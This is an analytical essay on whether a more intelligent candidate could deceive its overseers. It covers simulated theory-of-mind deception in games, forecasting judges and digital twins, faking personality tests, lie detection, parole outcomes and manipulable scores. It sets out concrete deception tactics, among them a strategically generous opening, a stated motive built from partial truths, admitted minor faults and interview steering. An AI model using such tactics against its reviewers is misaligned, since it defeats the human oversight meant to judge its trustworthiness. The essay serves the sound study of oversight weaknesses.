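- *t* is the current round, so *t* − 1 is the round just played.
- *h* is the history of offers and replies up to the round shown.
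- *a* is the sender's offer.
- *r* is the receiver's own action, which matters because threshold senders react to refusals.
- *P*(*a* | *ψ*, *r*) is the likelihood, meaning how probable that offer would be if the sender were of type *ψ*.
- *p*(*ψ* | *h*ₜ₋₂) is the receiver's belief before the latest offer, and *p*(*ψ* | *h*ₜ₋₁) is its belief afterwards.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". The receiver works out the right-hand side for each of the three types, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

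This works well as long as the sender is one of the three. A threshold sender nearly always opens with an offer close to zero, so the receiver soon recognises this kind of sender and refuses until the offers improve.

Alon and colleagues then replaced the simple sender with one that models the receiver. This deeper sender also tries to keep more than a threshold amount, but it can simulate how any offer would change the receiver's beliefs. It does best if the receiver believes it is a random sender, because the receiver will then accept almost anything.

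The deeper sender therefore opens with a fairly generous offer, such as half the money. A random sender makes this offer one time in eleven (about 9.1%). Suppose a threshold sender makes it 0.4% of the time, and the receiver began by thinking the three types equally likely. This one offer then raises the receiver's belief that the sender is random from 33% to about 92%.

Next, the sender cuts its offers sharply, which makes the receiver even more certain of its mistaken belief that the sender is random. A threshold sender raises its offer after a refusal and repeats it after an acceptance, so it would not suddenly offer less, whereas a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other. The receiver, which considers a random sender more likely than a threshold sender in every round, goes on accepting small amounts because it thinks refusing them would achieve nothing.

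On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. The higher figure is for the sender with the higher threshold. A random sender would keep half the money on average, so against that baseline the deceiver would keep about 70% to 85%.

The generous opening offer costs the sender money in the first round. Alon and colleagues distinguish this immediate effect from a gradual one, in which the offer changes the receiver's belief, the belief changes its replies, and the replies raise the sender's later income. The sender never says anything false, and the first offer is real money. A candidate could similarly turn down a small power early on, so that the panel thinks she doesn't want power and interprets her later requests accordingly.

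A person watching the game would probably become suspicious, because a random sender would make eleven offers in a row of a tenth or less only about once in 140 million games. But Bayes' rule only compares the types on the receiver's list with one another, and threshold senders fit the record even worse than random ones. The true explanation, a sender that is modelling the receiver, isn't on the list, so it starts with a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The same paper proposes a defence that checks whether the record fits every type on the list poorly.

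Alon and colleagues also simulated a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game uses one of two payoff tables, picked at random. The row player may know which, but the column player never does, and neither sees any winnings until the end. A simple row player who knows the table plays the row with the better average payoff. This reveals the table, so the column player can choose a column where it loses nothing. A deeper row player begins with the row that would suit the other table. The column player then infers the wrong table and chooses a column where it loses 4 points a round. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points.

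The advantage reversed when the column player was deeper. It saw through the bluff, identified the true table and won 2 points a round. The row player could not represent an opponent that deep, so it attributed the unexpected choices to random error. A successful deceiver can therefore be just as blind to an opponent one level deeper as its victims are to it.

### How far human overseers resemble the receiver

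Human overseers can suspect that a candidate is deceiving them. The panel in the earlier calculation, for example, assumed that one candidate in ten was untrustworthy. The receiver in Alon and colleagues' model cannot suspect deception, because it has no concept of being lied to. Alon and colleagues note that other researchers have studied agents who know that they may be lied to.

Suspecting deception may not be enough to detect it, though. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) formally describes an agent that can believe someone else is more sophisticated but cannot construct reasoning deeper than its own capacity allows. Likewise, a reviewer may be sure that a clever candidate has prepared for her questions but have no idea how. She gives deception a probability above zero, but she does not know the likelihood in the formula because she cannot say what a deceiver would do in this candidate's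 place. If her best guess is that a deceiver would answer just as an honest person would, her estimate stays at 10% after the interview. She is still better off than the receiver, because she can limit the candidate's power based on that 10% and can raise her estimate if the candidate later makes a revealing mistake.

People can also add to their list of explanations. Anyone who has read about the generous opening can watch for it without becoming more intelligent, and an investigator can learn from frauds she would never have invented. So the barrier between levels is much lower for people than for programs with a fixed list, at least when the trick is already known. A candidate who knew her overseers had read about a trick could choose a different one. Alon and colleagues expect that a victim who responds by reasoning more deeply could start a "cognitively expensive arms race".

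Greater intelligence need not add a layer of mentalising either. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports on AI agents playing poker against one another. Agents with a memory of their opponents rose from level 0 to between levels 3 and 5, while those without one stayed at level 0 in all ten runs. Expert knowledge of poker did not make the agents with a memory reason more deeply. They averaged 3.3 with it and 3.5 without it, although those with it bluffed more often on the basis of what they expected their opponent to do. If people are at all similar, depth depends heavily on how much each side knows about the other. Good records would help overseers, and a candidate would gain as much from reading everything the overseers had published.

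People also reason to limited depths that differ from person to person, according to the summary of the experimental literature in *EnactToM* (2026). Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) add in *Mind Your Theory* that people change their depth during an interaction, which models with a fixed level have trouble reproducing, and that deeper reasoning takes more time and energy. People can miss another person's malice if they reason too shallowly, or see harm where there is none if they reason too deeply about a cooperative partner.

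The deceiver faces a similar problem. In Alon and colleagues' model, each agent assumes that the other is exactly one level below it. A sender three levels deeper than the receiver would prepare for a much more sophisticated opponent than the one it faced, and its cleverness could be wasted. An enhanced mind would therefore have to judge how deeply its overseers were thinking and think only slightly more deeply than they did.

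An enhanced mind might use spare computing power to consider more models at each level instead of adding levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent at level *l* that considers *M* models at each level has to solve on the order of *Mˡ* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4. A mind with a hundred times its overseers' computing power could go from level 2 to level 4, or stay at level 2 and consider a hundred models at each level instead of ten. The second choice seems more useful against real people, who differ in temper, loyalties and expertise as well as in how deeply they reason.

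The simulated sender knew the receiver's decision rule exactly, including how often the receiver made random errors. A real candidate would have to infer the rule from what she could observe, and a wrong guess might waste her opening concession or arouse suspicion. Psychologists can measure how much intelligence improves such guesses.

The receiver also has to answer alone, before the next round begins, while a panel can study a case together for months. Its members have different experience, so one of them is more likely to think of the true explanation. They can also reread the whole record and check whether any of their explanations fits it. In the ultimatum game, rereading the series of low offers would probably have been enough to show that none of the receiver's explanations did.

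A panel reviewing a candidate may have less evidence to find than there is in the game. The deceptive sender gains in every round, so evidence builds up as the game goes on, but a candidate can behave perfectly until the panel has appointed her. In that case, months of study help only if her record differs in some way from an honest person's. If the panel keeps questioning her during those months, she also has longer to prepare, especially if she is a fast emulation.

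## How well a more intelligent mind could predict its overseers' judgments

An enhanced candidate, unlike the simulated sender, would have to infer her panel's decision rule, mainly from four sources. The overseers' written criteria describe what they believe they are looking for. Their past decisions show what they do when two criteria conflict, for example when a candidate is frank about a serious mistake. Their reactions in conversation show how this particular panel is responding that day. Where these sources leave gaps, she can use general knowledge of psychology to estimate what most people would do in a reviewer's place. If the overseers review her repeatedly, she can also use each verdict to check and correct her guesses.

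Researchers have tried to predict judges, survey respondents and players in simple games, and have checked whether more intelligent people do it better.

### Written rules and past decisions

The US Supreme Court makes a good test because its rules, opinions and votes are public. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) describe a contest they ran to predict the Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002. It compared a statistical model with 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. The model was built from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used six facts about each new case, such as the subject area, the type of party bringing the appeal and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, but not the legal arguments. The experts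 could use any information they liked, and usually about three of them predicted each case.

The model correctly predicted 75.0% of 68 case outcomes and the experts 59.1%. The two were nearly level on the votes of individual justices, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts. Much of the gap in outcomes came from Sandra Day O'Connor's votes, which were often decisive and which the experts predicted least accurately. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) reports that experts in the same contest did best with the more ideologically extreme justices and had difficulty with the centrists. A candidate before a divided panel would have the same problem, since the member she most needs to predict has the least obvious leanings.

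The model was crude. Two affirmative-action cases in 2003, one about law-school admissions and one about undergraduate admissions, had the same six characteristics, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did so only in the undergraduate case. The experts did better when a narrow point of law decided the case. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, which was about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

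Written criteria therefore help most when they are precise, and "is this person trustworthy?" is far vaguer than a rule about moving lawsuits. Where the rules leave room for disagreement, knowing them may help very little. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three AI language models of the time on questions that had divided real judges. The models agreed with the court's decision on between 46% and 54% of the questions, about the same as random guessing.

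Longer records have not made the Court much more predictable. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz et al., 2017) describes a model that covers nearly two centuries and correctly predicts 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of votes. Over the past century, it beat a simple baseline tuned with hindsight by nearly 5%. Such baselines do well because the Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to hear, so a forecaster can look skilful by always predicting reversal.

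The 2002 contest covered a single term, and Martin and colleagues warn that the result might not hold in others. Still, it suggests that a complete record can be more useful for predicting decisions than insight into the people making them. Lawyers concentrate on a few leading cases, and nobody could give equal weight to all 628. An enhanced mind with a better memory might be able to, while also following the arguments, and so combine the strengths of both sides in the contest. But a panel that reviews enhanced candidates won't have decided 628 cases, and the first such panel won't have decided any. The candidate would have to study the members' writings and their conduct in earlier jobs.

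### Simulating a particular person

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's writings predict the judge's next decision. Language models built a profile of a justice by reading past opinions and scoring them on fourteen scales, such as whether the justice leaned towards natural law or legal positivism. The researchers then gave models the profile and the facts of a new case, but not the justice's name, and asked them to predict the justice's answer to the main yes-or-no question in the case.

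In each of the 110 test cases, a majority opinion and a dissent gave opposite answers. A model without a profile could not tell the two authors apart and would be right exactly half the time. Ten models given profiles averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%.

They were right on 83% of majority opinions but only 41% of dissents. Even without a profile, the models had chosen the majority's answer 91% of the time, perhaps partly because they remembered the cases from their training. The profiles raised accuracy on dissents from 9% to 41%, but usually didn't outweigh the models' expectation of what a typical justice would say. The profiles are also somewhat uncertain. When three law-trained readers scored the test opinions on the same scales, any two of them agreed only 69% of the time.

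Other researchers build "digital twins", which are language models that answer new questions as a particular person would. To build them, Toubia and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that 88 of the questions serve as the test, so the twin never sees the person's answers to them. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' average accuracy was 72%. That is 88% of the score people get for matching their own earlier answers when asked again, which implies that people score about 82%.

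Much of the twins' accuracy may involve no knowledge of the individual, so it doesn't show that they know people nearly as well as people know themselves. Someone who guessed that every adult was of average height would usually be off by only a few centimetres without knowing anything about any individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many language models stayed close to the population average when predicting people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

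A candidate also needs to know how a verdict would change if she answered differently. Survey experiments similarly measure how much people's answers shift when researchers change the question or the situation. *Funhouse Mirrors* reports that twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans, although Toubia and colleagues call the replication of average effects generally good. If the lower estimate is right, a simulated reviewer could predict the real reviewer's opinions fairly accurately but predict poorly what would change them.

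More data about a reviewer would not necessarily fix this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) notes that covering more of a person's life does not by itself produce a faithful twin. The evidence on summaries is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories* reports that Park and colleagues (2024) lost little accuracy when they replaced interview transcripts with summaries, but that summaries of the Twin-2K-500 surveys did worse than the full record. Perhaps a good interviewer asks about things that matter and that a long survey misses. If so, an evening's conversation with a reviewer could be more useful to a candidate than a large file of the reviewer's opinions.

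### Reading reactions

More intelligent people are slightly better at reading others. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) combined 38 samples with a total of 2,988 participants, who had taken an intelligence test or similar measure as well as a test of judging strangers. In one widely used test of judging strangers, participants watch or listen to short clips of a woman and choose which of two descriptions fits what she is expressing. The average correlation between intelligence and accuracy in judging others was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A later meta-analysis of emotion recognition, with 133 samples, found the same average correlation.

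With a correlation of 0.19, someone with an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the mean, would on average be 0.57 standard deviations above the mean at reading people, or better than about 72% of the population. If the relationship stayed linear up to an IQ of 200, someone with that IQ would on average read strangers better than about 90% of the population.

This probably understates the advantage somewhat. Murphy and Hall point out that correcting for measurement error in the tests would make the correlation stronger. If the true correlation were 0.30, for example, the person with an IQ of 200 would read others better than about 98% of people. Participants also judged strangers, so the studies provide little evidence about how well a candidate could read reviewers she has known for years. They also provide little evidence about spotting insincerity. Only one sample tested whether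 people could detect deception, and its correlation of 0.14 among 100 people could easily be due to chance.

Understanding other people's intentions seems to be partly separate from reasoning ability. In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020) tested 730 Spanish schoolchildren on reasoning and on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and found a correlation of 0.28 between the two. The children then played a game in which one child chose how to split ten tokens and the other could give one back. An even split was generous if the first child could have taken eight, but self-interested if the only alternative was to take two. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to take this difference into account when deciding whether to return a token, while reasoning ability had no effect.

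An enhancement that raised a candidate's IQ might therefore make her only moderately better at telling what a reviewer's frown meant. She could partly compensate for this limited gain with practice and preparation.

### Guessing what other people will guess

Economists study strategic prediction with a number-guessing game. *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2016) uses a version in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to 70% of the average wins $6. If everyone expected everyone else to reason perfectly, they would all choose 0, because any higher number would give somebody a reason to go lower.

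Real players stop much earlier. Level-*k* models describe this by assigning each player a level, *k*, according to how many steps of reasoning she takes. In Gill and Prowse's version, a level-0 player copies the average from the last round. A level-1 player expects the others to do that and chooses 70% of it, a level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1, and so on:

guess = 0.7*ᵏ* × the last round's average

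If the last average was 40, players at levels 0 to 3 choose 40, 28, 20 and 14. Suppose one opponent is at level 0 and the other at level 1. If a player chooses the theoretically perfect 0, the average is about 23 and the target about 16, so she loses to the opponent who chose 28. If she chooses 20, the target is about 20.5 and she wins. Like the deceptive sender, she does best by staying only slightly ahead of the others.

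Gill and Prowse gave 780 students a test of abstract reasoning and divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The students stayed in the same groups of three for ten rounds and saw everyone's choices after each round. In the first round, the two halves' average guesses were 42.9 and 43.6, and the difference in earnings was too small to be meaningful. The higher-scoring students pulled ahead later. In mixed groups, they earned 27 cents more per round than the others over the first five rounds, 44 cents more per round over the next five, and 79 cents more in the last round, when the average prize per player was $2.

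Learning from feedback evidently mattered more than initial cleverness. According to Gill and Prowse's model, about 60% of abler students in mixed groups moved up a level of reasoning during the game, compared with 28% of the others. The abler students also reasoned more deeply when their opponents were abler, while the less able did not adjust. But the differences in depth were small. In groups of similar ability, the abler students averaged level 1.97 and the others 1.63.

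A candidate would usually get much less feedback than these students. A panel may tell her only that she passed, perhaps once every few years, and its members may change in between. She would learn much faster if her overseers explained their verdicts or interviewed her every month.

Thinking further ahead can even be a disadvantage. In another game, Fe and colleagues let children ask for one to six tokens. Each child received what she asked for, plus ten more if she asked for exactly one fewer than her partner. An unreflective player asks for six, a level-1 player for five and a level-2 player for four. Given how the other children played, asking for five earned 6.8 tokens on average and asking for six earned 6.0, but asking for four earned only 5.9 because too few of the others asked for five. A one-standard-deviation gain in either reasoning ability or theory of mind raised the share of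 level-1 choices from roughly 19% to 21%.

### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

Some of the variation in people's judgments is noise. A reviewer may pass a file on Tuesday that she would have failed on Monday, and a forecaster who has only the file cannot know which day she will review it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the same point about digital twins, whose accuracy has an upper limit because human answers are noisy and depend on context.

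Retest scores only give a range for this limit. Suppose a reviewer would pass each of her files 90% of the time. Two separate readings of a file would agree 82% of the time (81% both passes, 1% both fails). A forecaster who always predicted a pass would be right 90% of the time, which is more often than the reviewer agrees with herself. But a reviewer who is completely consistent on 64% of files and decides the other 36% at random, with even odds, would have the same retest score, and nobody could predict her verdicts more than 82% of the time. For pass-or-fail verdicts with a retest rate of 82%, the best possible accuracy therefore lies between 82% and 90%.

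A candidate could get past this limit only by finding out what causes the noise. If a reviewer is harsher after sleeping badly, a candidate who notices that the reviewer looks exhausted can predict part of the variation that would seem random to someone who had only the file. An enhanced mind might find more of these clues, but it could not use clues it had no way of observing. If overseers choose by lot which part of its work to inspect, understanding them better would not help it predict the choice.

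A panel's vote can be easier to predict than the votes of its members. If three reviewers each have a 90% chance of passing a candidate and decide independently, the majority will pass her 97% of the time, because a single vote to fail her doesn't change the result. This advantage disappears if one reviewer is certain to pass her and another is certain to fail her. The third reviewer then decides the result, and if that reviewer still has a 90% chance of passing her, a prediction that she will pass is right only 90% of the time.

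Deliberation also makes prediction harder, because the members no longer decide independently. A doubt that occurs to one of them by chance may persuade the others, and the candidate isn't there to see it. But members who influence one another also provide information about one another. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that correctly predicted 83% of Supreme Court justices' votes from the other eight votes in the same case and all nine justices' votes in earlier cases, without using what the cases were about. A candidate would not have the other votes before the decision, but if one member let his opinion slip, she could update her predictions for the rest.

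Some systems are unpredictable even though their rules are simple. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023) considers an idealised ball bouncing between three round bumpers. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents measurements much finer than an atom, and a more intelligent mind could not overcome that limit by reasoning better.

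Nobody has shown that a panel's discussion is chaotic in this strict sense, but small accidents, such as who speaks first, can change its course. The same essay observes that professional pinball players still get high scores, because they catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable. A candidate might similarly keep an interview on subjects where she knows how the reviewers react.

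### Predicting a verdict rather than a life

To predict somebody's life, a forecaster has to get a long series of events right, and each depends on the ones before. If she could predict each turning point with 90% accuracy, she would have a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right and about a 0.5% chance of getting fifty. A review has one main outcome, which comes soon and has only two possible values. The candidate doesn't have to know what the reviewers will say to each other or which sentence they will remember, provided these details don't change the result.

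She also starts with a strong prior. If honest candidates pass 95% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, anyone who resembles one can predict a pass and usually be right without knowing anything about the panel. It is harder to identify what would make her fail. For that she mainly needs to judge which of two things would trouble a reviewer more, such as a gap in her record or a poor excuse for it. She can get this right even if she overestimates how much both would trouble the reviewer.

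A rough model of a reviewer may be enough to predict her judgments. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a lossy representation, because no set of data captures a whole person, and says a twin should behave as a similar person could. Such a twin could still be a good guide to the reviewer's verdict if similar people react to the same things. It would be least useful for a reviewer with unusual standards, much as the models in Zheng and colleagues' tests did badly on dissenting justices.

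### Beyond the ordinary range of intelligence

There is no good reason to assume that the relationship behind the 0.19 correlation stays linear up to an IQ of 200. Skill at reading faces might stop improving once a person notices every visible cue. But a much more intelligent person might invent better methods that the short tests give nobody a chance to use, such as keeping a statistical record of a reviewer's pauses.

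The guessing game offers a hint that the line could get steeper. Gill and Prowse found that small differences in reasoning ability mainly affected the behaviour of students who were already able. But the two halves of their student sample differed by an average of only seven points on a 60-question test, a very small difference compared with the gap between an enhanced mind and its overseers.

It is also unclear why Supreme Court forecasts have stayed around 70% to 75% accurate. If the remaining errors are noise, an enhanced mind would do little better than a decision tree using six facts. But the errors could also come from missing information, such as what the justices say to each other in private, and a mind that could infer this from public clues might do much better. The accuracy figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

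Noise in overseers' judgments limits how well a mind of any intelligence can predict them, as long as the information available to it stays the same. A panel could estimate its own limit by judging some old files a second time, with the names removed. If the new verdicts matched the old ones 98% of the time, a good enough forecaster could predict nearly all of them, because the panel's consistency, otherwise a virtue in a judge, would leave little noise to limit prediction.

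## Presenting motives that a review will accept

To get a better verdict than the one they predict, a candidate has to show the panel a motive it will approve of, and keep showing it for as long as anyone is watching. Interviewers, personality testers and parole boards have long encountered this behaviour, and psychologists have measured how well ordinary people do it. Intelligence seems to help people work out what an assessor wants more than it helps them say it convincingly.

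### Putting a motive together

The candidate from the earlier interview might really want to run the laboratory without anyone overruling her. She would begin with what she has inferred about the panel, which is that it values caution and likes people who admit mistakes. She would then need a motive that suits those preferences and also explains her past. If she has founded two companies, she can't claim to dislike being in charge. But she could say that both companies taught her how badly things go when nobody can stop the founder. This would explain the same facts while suggesting that she wants someone to be able to overrule her.

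The candidate's stated motive also has to hold up outside the interview, because the panel may talk to her deputy, her old colleagues and her sister. If she claims to welcome criticism, she must welcome it at work too, even on a bad day. An enhanced mind might easily remember what it had told everyone, but it would still have to accept the criticism, and each time it gave way it would lose a little of what it wanted. The easiest motive to keep up is therefore one that the candidate partly has, since she only needs to leave something out. People usually seem to lie this way. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that most lies are part of otherwise truthful statements.

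A candidate who seemed to have no faults would worry most panels, so she admits to a few. She chooses faults that fit her record and matter little to the decision, such as impatience when the panel is mainly worried about honesty. The admission may also make her other answers more believable, much as the generous first offer did in the ultimatum game. Faking a bad impression may draw on the same skill as faking a good one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* found a general ability behind success at three tests of faking good and two of faking bad. The two tests of faking bad also shared a component of their own, so the skills overlap only in part.

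### Working out what the assessor wants

Personality questionnaires provide the clearest evidence on this step, because researchers can ask people to fake and compare their answers with a known target. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, people told to make a good impression raise their scores on the five main personality traits by about half to two thirds of a standard deviation. Applicants also raise their scores. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that tested the same people in high-stakes and low-stakes situations. Their average scores were moderately higher when the stakes were high.

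Raising every score is easy, but different jobs call for different profiles. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, asked 210 adults to answer as if they were applying to be a pilot, a tour guide and a television or radio announcer. People who did each job had rated how much of each trait it required, and these ratings set the target. The researchers scored the faked answers for "shape", meaning whether a person's high and low answers came in the right places, and "elevation", meaning how far the answers were from the right overall level.

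The participants also took tests of reasoning, general knowledge and recognising emotions in faces. Together, these abilities explained 39% of the differences between people in shape but only about 2% of those in elevation. Knowledge had the strongest link with shape (0.50, on the same scale as a correlation), followed by recognising emotions (0.32) and reasoning (0.22). The match in shape also varied with the job, averaging 0.59 for the pilot and 0.14 for the announcer on the shorter questionnaire, where 1 would be perfect. Presumably more people have a clear picture of what a pilot should be like.

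The 39% figure is uncertain because it includes a correction for measurement error, the measure of faking was not very reliable, and the plausible effect of knowledge ranges from almost nothing to more than the whole scale. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, a study of high-stakes assessments, reports only weak to moderate correlations between faking and intelligence, mental speed and arithmetic. So more able people probably fake better, but how much better is not yet known.

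Psychologists who study job interviews call the corresponding skill the ability to identify criteria, which means knowing what personnel managers want to hear. Geiger and colleagues consider it essentially the same as faking ability, with similar links to other mental abilities. They suggest that employers might not mind faking, because the abilities that help someone fake a questionnaire also help her do the job, so a faked questionnaire can still predict who will perform well. An overseer has more reason to mind, because she is trying to find out whether the candidate is honest, and a dishonest candidate can identify the criteria just as well as an honest one.

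If knowledge matters more than quick reasoning, preparation would help an enhanced mind a great deal. Most people guessed the announcer's profile badly, but someone who had read the ratings would have known it.

### Saying it convincingly

Once the candidate has chosen a motive, she has to present it to people who may doubt her. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined the results of experiments in which untrained people judged whether others were lying. Their judgments were correct 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements as true but only 47% of lies as lies. If one candidate in ten is untrustworthy and lies to the panel, and the panel is no more accurate than this, a candidate it believes still has an 8.8% chance of being untrustworthy, down from 10%.

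Most of these judges had only the statement and the speaker's manner to go on, whereas a panel can check facts. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a 2020 review, concludes that decades of work have not found a single reliable non-verbal sign of lying. It also finds no scientific support for looking for fleeting facial expressions, a method many courses teach.

Better interviewers would not help much. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covering 12,704 judges and 6,060 speakers, in which differences in judges' ability were negligible and speakers differed more. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) write in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* that Bond and DePaulo's results suggest people vary more in how detectable their lies are than in how well they detect lies, and vary most in how credible they seem in general.

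A person can seem credible without being a skilled liar. In an experiment described by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants believed about 71% of true messages and 69% of false ones. Some speakers were more likely to be believed whether or not they were telling the truth, but there was little sign that anyone was a brilliant liar. A candidate with a trustworthy manner would therefore do well in an interview even without a special talent for deception, and an honest candidate with an awkward manner would do badly.

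Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues tested whether more intelligent people tell more believable lies. They had 400 Polish adults make statements about controversial topics, such as whether vaccination should be compulsory. Each person made two spoken statements, one giving their real opinion and one giving the opposite, and did the same in writing. Three judges read each statement, with the spoken ones transcribed, and decided whether it was the person's real opinion. People who scored higher on a reasoning test told more believable spoken lies, but their scores explained only about 3% of the variation. That is a correlation of roughly 0.17, close to the 0.19 correlation between intelligence and skill at reading other people. There was no clear effect for written lies.

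Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think the difference comes from preparation. Participants had to start speaking as soon as they learned the topic, but they could plan and edit what they wrote. A panel that surprises candidates with questions to prevent rehearsal may therefore help the cleverer liars. Surprise would also gain the panel little against a fast emulation.

The judges also tended to believe longer statements. Statements that at least two of the three judges believed averaged roughly 270 words, against 170 for the others. The true statements were not the only long ones, and anyone can talk for longer. A mind that kept records of which answers people believed could easily find this kind of pattern.

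Intelligence appears to have a much smaller effect on how well people lie than on how well they match a job profile, although the studies measured different abilities in different ways. If the difference is real, enhancement would improve a candidate's choice of motive more than her delivery. That may be enough to pass a review, since judges in the lying experiments missed about half of the lies told by people of ordinary ability.

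### Offenders before release boards

Prisons offer a more realistic test, because the reviewers have a file and the person under review badly wants to pass. Psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, manipulation and impulsive, antisocial behaviour, is also one of the most studied human failings, and psychologists score it with a standard checklist. If long familiarity with a failing protects observers, it should protect them here.

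*Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) found that offenders who scored high on psychopathy were about 2.5 times as likely as others to be granted conditional release. The sample was 310 men in the Canadian federal prison system, including some whose crimes were not sexual. The high scorers had committed more violent and non-violent offences, which should have counted against them. Porter and colleagues had predicted that such men would put on "a good show", and concluded that they are very good at persuading parole boards.

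The researchers worked from files, however, and did not test how the men performed at the hearings. Men with high scores might also have applied for release more often, or been more willing to tell a board what it hoped to hear. A man with ordinary persuasive skill who applied repeatedly could end up with more successes than a talented one who applied once.

Laboratory results favour the explanation that these people try harder or more often. Wright and colleagues put 75 adults into groups of five, where they took turns giving true or false opinions for 20 to 30 seconds while the other four judged them. The best liars and the best judges won £50 prizes. Psychopathic traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain) did not help people lie convincingly. An earlier meta-analysis likewise found no evidence that Machiavellian people are better at deception.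 But Wright's sample of 75 would miss a weak relationship more often than not, and the participants were healthy volunteers rather than prisoners. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a 2026 review, reports that people with such traits lie more often, and that narcissistic people are more inclined to think others believe them.

Prisoners can also show a board that they behaved well in treatment. Seto and Barbaree reported in 1999 that sex offenders who scored higher on psychopathy and behaved better in treatment were almost four times as likely as other offenders to commit a serious new offence after release. This seemed to be strong evidence that the most dangerous men had learned what their therapists wanted. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer and used more complete records from a national police database. Psychopathy still predicted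 new offences, but behaviour in treatment no longer did, either alone or in combination with psychopathy. The researchers found that the fuller records, not the longer follow-up, had reduced the differences between the groups.

The corrected result is less dramatic but still a problem for a board. Men who behaved well in treatment reoffended about as often as men who behaved badly, so good behaviour is neither a warning sign nor a reassurance. Even the link between psychopathy and reoffending is inconsistent. *Recidivism and treatment behaviour among high-risk/high-need sexual offenders with psychopathic traits* (2020) tracked 117 men for an average of almost seven years after treatment and found no clear difference in sexual and violent reoffending between those with high and low psychopathy scores.

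None of these men was an enhanced mind, and nothing suggests they were unusually intelligent. At most, the Canadian result shows that people with a well-known failing can do better than others in a review meant to catch it. The evidence does not show that they did better by deceiving anyone more skilfully.

### Why higher stakes can make a measure worse

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in the quality a measure is meant to capture and in their skill at inflating it. The paper shows that as people gain more from a high result, the result reveals more about this skill and less about how they would have behaved with nothing to gain.

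Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, uses a simple version of the model. Applied to a review for trustworthiness, it is:

score = trustworthiness + *m* × *β* × gaming ability

- Trustworthiness is the score the candidate would get if nothing depended on it.
- Gaming ability is how readily this candidate can inflate her score.
- *β* is how strongly the panel's decision depends on the score.
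- *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate, for everyone.

The formula follows from a trade-off between reward and effort. Each extra point on the score earns the candidate *β* units of whatever the panel awards. Each point of inflation takes more effort than the last, and the effort for one more point is the inflation so far divided by (*m* × gaming ability). She stops when that effort equals *β*, which happens when the inflation reaches *m* × *β* × gaming ability.

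Suppose one candidate has a trustworthiness of 7 and a gaming ability of 1, while another has a trustworthiness of 5 and a gaming ability of 4. The last column of the table covers a pool of candidates in which the two qualities vary by the same amount and are unrelated.

| *m* × *β* | Score of the more trustworthy candidate | Score of the better gamer | Share of variation in scores due to trustworthiness |
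|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 20% |

The more trustworthy candidate scores higher when little depends on the score, but as the stakes rise, the candidate who is better at gaming it overtakes her, even though neither has changed.

The damage comes from differences in gaming ability. If all candidates could inflate their scores equally, the panel would still rank them in the right order. The panel would do worst when enhanced candidates were mixed with ordinary ones, or when enhanced candidates differed greatly in gaming ability. If gaming ability varied three times as much as trustworthiness in the middle row of the table, only 10% of the variation in scores would come from trustworthiness.

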